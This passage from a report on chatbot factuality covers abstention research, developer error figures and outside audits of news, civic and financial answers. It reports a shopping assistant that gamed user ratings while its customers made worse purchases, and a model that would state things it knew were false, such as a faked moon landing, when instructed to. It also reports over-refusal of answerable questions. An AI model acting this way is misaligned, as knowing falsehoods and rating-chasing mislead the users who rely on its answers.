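To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues fitted an adjustable gate to each of the network's components. They found that about 5% of the components in a typical model influenced whether it answered or abstained. Those that favour answering were mostly in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining were mostly in later ones. Multiplying the output of the answering components by 10 almost eliminated needless abstentions, but even when the output of the abstaining components was multiplied by as much as 1,000, the models still answered many unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signal to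 abstain arrives late and is often too weak to reverse the push towards answering.

Removing the components that favour answering made the models answer more often, which fits this account less neatly. These components apparently also help to distinguish the two kinds of question.

The finding is useful even if the explanation is incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network that uses these components to decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the model's own, and it refused 13% of the answerable questions, compared with the model's 32%. It also improved decisions by an average of 7 points on two question sets not used in its training.

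The study covers only questions without an answer, so it doesn't address wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a birthday the model learned from a misprint.

### Training the model or filtering its answers

Developers can train a model to abstain or leave it unchanged and filter its answers. To compare the two, Zhang and colleagues split the error rate among answers into parts:

$$e=\frac{e_0}{c}-g-\frac{1-c}{c}\,w$$

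Here *e*<sub>0</sub> is the model's original error rate without abstention, *c* is coverage, and *w* is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. The term *g* is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the answers given. A filter doesn't change any answers, so its *g* is zero. In the table of 1,000 questions, 244 of the 400 answers withheld at 60% coverage are wrong, so *w* is 0.61. The error rate *e* is then 0.30/0.6 − (0.4/0.6) × 0.61, or 9.3%.

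Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a training method that scores "I don't know" below a right answer and above a wrong one. Of the answers TruthRL withheld, 84% would have been wrong, about the same share as for semantic entropy applied to the untrained model. TruthRL still had a lower error rate at the same coverage because training had also improved the answers (average *g* of 5%).

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly and then filtered the answers with a probe. At equal coverage, the error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, but it was lower in only 17 of 27 comparisons, so the two methods performed similarly. The filter's main advantage is that a developer can move its threshold at any time. TruthRL's coverage, by contrast, barely changed when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards for abstaining, although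 its developers had found a clearer effect in their own experiments with retrieval.

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tests a gate that needs no access to the model's internals. The gate scores three things from 0 to 1: agreement among three answers, agreement after rewording the question, and the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied text. It blocks the answer if the three scores average below 0.45.

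The test used only 50 questions and three older OpenAI models. The gate released answers to every answerable question, but with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini it also released answers to seven of the ten questions on which two supplied sources contradicted each other. The models had picked one source and kept repeating its answer, so all three scores were high enough to pass. Telling the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented answers to all ten of these questions, but it also made the models refuse one of the ten answerable questions. With the gate and the instruction together, the system gave an answer it should have withheld on 0% to 4% of the 50 questions. Ten questions of each kind are too few to estimate a rate, but the result clearly shows that a model can repeat an error consistently enough to pass the gate.

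### What a system that never errs must leave unanswered

Better signals can't completely prevent the loss of coverage. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) shows that for some families of yes-or-no questions, a program that always replies (with yes, no or an abstention) and is never wrong must abstain on some questions that have a definite answer.

In a standard example, a checker is asked whether a program prints 0 when given its own text as input. Suppose the checker always replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and is never wrong. We can use it to build another program, *D*, which passes its input to the checker, prints 1 if the checker replies "yes", and prints 0 otherwise.

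When *D* is given its own text, it prints 1 if the checker replies "yes" and 0 if the checker replies "no", so either reply is wrong. A checker that never errs must therefore reply "I don't know". *D* then prints 0, so the right answer was "yes", which anyone could have found by running *D*.

Adding a special case for *D* doesn't help, because the same construction works against the improved checker. Giving the checker unlimited time doesn't help much either. It could run each program, which would settle every program that prints something, but it would wait forever for programs that never finish. A product with a time limit would have to abstain on some of these questions.

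Imamura presents this as a consequence of known results in the theory of computation. An earlier impossibility theorem by Xu and colleagues concerned systems that must answer every question, so it didn't rule out systems that can abstain. Imamura allows abstention, which reduces coverage. The same limit applies to deciding whether statements can be proved or refuted in a sufficiently rich system of arithmetic. It doesn't apply to arithmetic with addition alone, where a known procedure settles every question.

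The theorem doesn't establish how many questions a product must decline in practice. Birthdays and capitals form a finite list, so a correct table could answer every question about them. Most products will have to decline questions because of missing evidence and weak confidence signals long before they reach the theorem's limit.

### Silence and what users want

A claim about errors should be rejected if it leaves out coverage, because a product that never answers never says anything false. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an abstention rule that was 94% to 100% accurate on one set of trivia questions but answered only 1% to 6% of them. Even with 6% coverage and no errors, it would score only 0.06 per question. A product that answered 60% of the questions with a 5% error rate would score 0.30 at a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer,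 and more at lower penalties. The scoring rule therefore gives no credit for abstaining and rewards every additional answer that is reliable enough.

The objection that users prefer answers is harder to meet. Imamura cites 2024 experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident or unmarked falsehoods to an admission that the system didn't know. If developers train and select products by user ratings, that preference will discourage abstention. The shopping assistant trained for immediate satisfaction illustrates the risk, since its ratings rose while its customers made worse purchases.

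Users' preference for confident answers can make abstention unprofitable, though no less effective at preventing false answers. That preference also depends on what users know when they rate a reply. Someone who asks about a filing deadline may prefer a confident date to "I don't know", then change their mind when the date turns out to be wrong and they miss the deadline.

A product can also make abstention more useful than a bare "I don't know". It could give its best guess and say that its confidence is low. However, Kalai and colleagues prefer withholding the answer in many applications, and warn that some users disregard statements of low confidence. If asked for the botanist's date of birth, the product could say that the university's page doesn't give one and suggest asking the university's archive.

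## How far deployed products are truthful

In OpenAI's tests, the best ChatGPT model of 2025 made a major factual error in about one response in twenty. Outside auditors have found problems in a third to more than half of the chatbot answers they graded. The results differ largely because the testers ask different questions and count different things as errors.

### Developers' own figures

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers four models answering ordinary ChatGPT requests with web search available. The last column is calculated from the share of incorrect claims and the number of correct ones.

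| Model | Share of claims wrong | Responses with a major error | Right claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

gpt-5-thinking made about 70% fewer wrong claims per response than o3 and only 6% fewer right ones, so little of the improvement came from saying less. Between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, wrong claims fell by 38% and right ones by 13%, so shorter answers account for perhaps a third of that improvement.

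The 4.8% figure also covers only major errors. Responses from gpt-5-thinking averaged about 7.5 claims, and if errors were independent, 29% of responses would contain at least one error, major or minor. The true share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster, but it could still be several times 4.8%.

Figures from 2026 are hard to compare with these. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The starting figure is far above the 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking a year earlier, so OpenAI was almost certainly measuring something else. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that OpenAI's safety tests, datasets and graders change over time, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable. OpenAI also corrected the card's results on HealthBench, a health benchmark, nineteen days after publication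 because it had misconfigured the test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results without search on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that covers 41 topics and subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The two products are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, which means it got 78.5% of the questions right and 21.5% wrong if it answered all of them, and less than 21.5% wrong if it abstained on any.

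Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right and more wrong answers. Mythos 5 scored slightly higher. The older model is therefore the better choice on these questions for anyone who loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one.

The same benchmark can rank a model very differently depending on whether it measures knowledge or abstention. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first for the share of questions answered correctly but only 15th for its "non-hallucination rate", which measures how often a model abstains on the questions it doesn't get right. A poor rank on the second measure doesn't necessarily mean that users get more false answers. Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 10, while another gets 30 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 50. Of the questions it doesn't get right,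 the first answers two thirds wrongly instead of abstaining, and the second only 29%. Yet both give 20 wrong answers, and the first model's answers are more reliable, because 22% of them are wrong compared with 40% of the second's.

These tests were run on a model, and the product can behave differently. Anthropic ran its factual tests on Mythos 5.1, while the public uses Fable 5.1, whose filters pass some conversations to older models. In Anthropic's test of the full system, Opus 4.8 took over after cybersecurity blocks and Opus 5 after biology blocks. A company that builds a product on the model also adds its own instructions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert things it had recognised as false, such as that the moon landing was faked, when it was instructed to and judged the harm to be low.

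Its successor formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding from a biology exercise with experts that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and overestimated how new a small variation on existing work was. Lean can certify the proof, but no program can certify that an idea is new, because that depends on everything other people have published.

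### News answers

The BBC led the largest outside audit in 2025, and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, coordinated it. The audit covered more than 3,000 responses to news questions, in 14 languages and 18 countries, according to TechRadar's *Think you can trust ChatGPT and Gemini to give you the news?* Sims reports in *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* that around 45% of the responses had errors. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) gives the results by product.

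| Product | Responses with a significant problem | Responses with a sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Sourcing problems included giving no source at all, but a response without a source can still be true. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the smallest possible share of responses with some other significant problem, which is 4% for Gemini and 22% for Copilot. Gemini was clearly the worst at attributing its claims, but these figures don't show that it made the most false statements.

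A smaller BBC study from December 2024 found problems in 51% of responses. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* explains that 45 BBC journalists judged answers to 100 questions on accuracy, attribution, impartiality and other criteria, including how the chatbots handled BBC material. The fall to 45% in the later study is weak evidence of progress, since that study added many languages and countries. The judges were experts on the news in question, but they worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience.

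A separate test from the same year had similar results. Desmarais (2025), in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, reports that a US company that rates news sites found false information in one in three answers from the ten most popular chatbots.

### Civic questions and fresh falsehoods

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested chatbots in two ways, with different results. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. On many questions the answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects.

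Some chatbots presented old policies or figures as current, which was a recurring weakness. Others gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations.

Repeating a test daily catches mistakes that a single test would usually miss. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly on 10% of days, one test has a 90% chance of missing the error. The chance that 70 daily tests all miss it is about 0.06%, assuming the days are independent.

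In the other test, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims and fake images that were circulating online, both before and after it published its own corrections. Several chatbots gave misinformation both times. Before publication, a search may have found little reliable material, and the chatbots should have said that the claims were unconfirmed. After publication, at least one good source existed, so the remaining failures can't be blamed on a lack of published evidence, although a single correction may have ranked below many copies of the false claim.

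### Financial questions

The worst recent figures come from *Artificial Authority*, a report by Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advisers. According to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026), Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions about matters such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax, five times each. Among the 17 models still in use, an average of 57% of responses failed. The failure rate ranged from 39% for Claude Opus 5, with its reasoning mode on, to 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

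"Failed" had a strict meaning. A response passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If an answer needs eight such items, and a model supplies each correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole answer passes only

$$0.9^8\approx 43\%$$

of the time. That happens to be the average pass rate in the study.

Randall's breakdown of the failures allows a rough estimate of how many responses were false and not merely incomplete. Omissions and other incompleteness made up 55.5% of failures, invented rules 6.1%, outdated guidance 2.3% and other categories the remaining 36%. If the incomplete answers contained nothing false, then between about 5% and 25% of all responses contained something false. Even the lower figure is serious for someone planning a pension, who can also lose as much money from an omitted deadline as from a wrong one. Saturn's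 customers are advisers who compete with free chatbots, so the company has a commercial interest in a high failure rate, but that doesn't explain why some models did so much better than others.

Models failed 46% of the easiest questions, which required no calculation, and 88% of the hardest, which combined several tax rules. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%.

### Why developers and auditors disagree

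OpenAI drew its 2025 test from people's requests to ChatGPT, many of which are presumably easy, while auditors choose subjects where they expect mistakes or where mistakes matter. Full Fact's two tests illustrate how much the choice of questions affects the result, because chatbots that avoided well-known misinformation still accepted new false claims.

Recent events are especially difficult for a model that answers from memory. The training data for Fable 5.1 ends in June 2026, so the model can learn of an August policy change only through search. The closed-book score of 0.57 therefore predicts little about how a product with search will handle the news. That depends more on the quality of the search and the sources.

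Differences between versions and settings also make it harder to tell how truthful a product is. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 August Update* that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most usage is at that setting, and capability tests at the highest. A headline capability result can therefore describe a version of the product that few people use. On Saturn's questions, the gap between free and paid models is 14 percentage points, which is larger than many of the improvements that developers announce.

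The largest differences probably come from the graders' standards. OpenAI's count of major errors, the broadcasters' count of significant problems and Saturn's all-or-nothing rule would produce very different failure rates on the same responses. OpenAI's measure is the most relevant of these for a user with a simple question, but someone about to act on a long answer about tax needs a measure closer to Saturn's.

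### Which condition failed

An auditor usually sees only the finished answer, and so must partly guess which component caused a failure. Magesh and colleagues could be more certain in their study of legal research tools because they also had the documents the tools had retrieved. Still, many of the reported errors suggest a particular weakness.

Some errors began with the sources. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that in the first BBC study Copilot relied on out-of-date articles for news about Scottish independence. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six commercial chatbots, found that they relied heavily on English-language pages even for questions about news in other languages. Five of the six BBC regional services in the study publish in languages other than English, yet nine of the ten most-cited sites were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia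 was the most cited. The chatbots also did worse in Hindi. An English page may be accurate but give different figures from the local report that the question was about.

Other products seem to have missed or ignored good information. In the December 2024 test, ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as prime minister and Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister, although both had left office and many web pages named their successors. Either the product didn't search the web or the model relied on its training data instead of the results. Instructions can also make a model stray from authoritative material. The Open Data Institute tested models on questions about British public services and found that giving them sample answers to imitate made their replies shorter and less accurate, with more information that the government's website didn't support.

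Gemini's results in the broadcasters' study are the clearest example of citation failure, and several audits of research agents found the same weakness. A missing source does less harm than a cited page that doesn't support the claim, because the reader can see that the source is missing.

A check against a reference text should have caught some of the plain errors. Perplexity stated that surrogacy is illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law doesn't regulate it. It also misquoted a statement that the singer Liam Payne's family made after his death. A program can compare a quotation with its source word for word, but checking that no Czech law bans surrogacy is much harder, because there may be no single page that says so. Saturn's invented rules are harder to catch than the misquotation but easier than the surrogacy error, because a checker can look for a cited rule in the tax authority's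 guidance and reject the answer if it finds nothing.

Chatbots could better avoid the last group of errors by qualifying their answers or asking a question than by declining to answer. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that Copilot said passengers were due a full refund for any cancelled or delayed flight, and that ChatGPT described travel insurance as compulsory for visits to Europe's Schengen area, although the law requires it only for people who need a visa. Similarly, a chatbot that doesn't know which of the UK's four nations a user lives in can ask, or give the rule for each. An abstention rule based on confidence may not help here, because a model can be rightly confident about the rule in England and still mislead someone in Scotland.

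### The reader as the last check

Developers often warn users to check important answers, which leaves the final check to the user. That works only if users reject wrong answers more often than right ones. In a 2026 experiment at Radboud University, people judged fluent answers with errors about as credible as correct ones. If users accept both equally often, the answers they accept are no more likely to be right than the product's answers overall.

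Saturn's report noted that wrong financial answers came in the same authoritative tone as right ones, so readers cannot tell them apart by style. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* says people follow bad advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. If the cited page addresses the claim, readers who open it have independent evidence and can judge the answer much better.

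Users don't seem to choose the most accurate products. In a test by Which?, reported in *Can you trust AI?*, Perplexity scored highest. ChatGPT scored second lowest, although almost half of the AI users in a survey used it. If accuracy brings in few customers, a developer has less reason to pay for an extra check or to let its product decline more questions.

### What products can reveal about feasibility

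A product that is rarely wrong about some kind of question proves that such reliability is possible. Frequent errors are much weaker evidence that it is impossible, because the developer may have left out a component, chosen a cheaper model or had the product guess rather than abstain. Comparisons between products are more informative. Claude Opus 5 passed 61% of Saturn's tests and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 18%, although the same company built both on language models. Both had predictive training, so it can't explain the difference. It might explain some of the 39% of tests that Opus 5 failed, but auditing finished answers can't determine how many of those failures a better design would prevent.

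The samples are also small. Even a chatbot that answered all 22 of Full Fact's questions correctly could have an error rate of up to about 13% on questions of that kind, and asking the same questions every day doesn't narrow that range. A pass rate of 61% on 121 questions has a margin of error of up to nine points. Both calculations assume the questions were a random sample of what people ask, but they weren't.

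Error rates alone also can't show that answers depend on the facts. Lewis and colleagues tested this dependence by switching their system between two copies of Wikipedia. Outsiders can't switch the sources behind a commercial chatbot, but they can run a similar test when the law changes. Auditors who already ask the same question every day can record when a benefit rate or a voting rule changes and how many days each product takes to give the new one. The outdated answers that Full Fact found are cases where that delay was too long.
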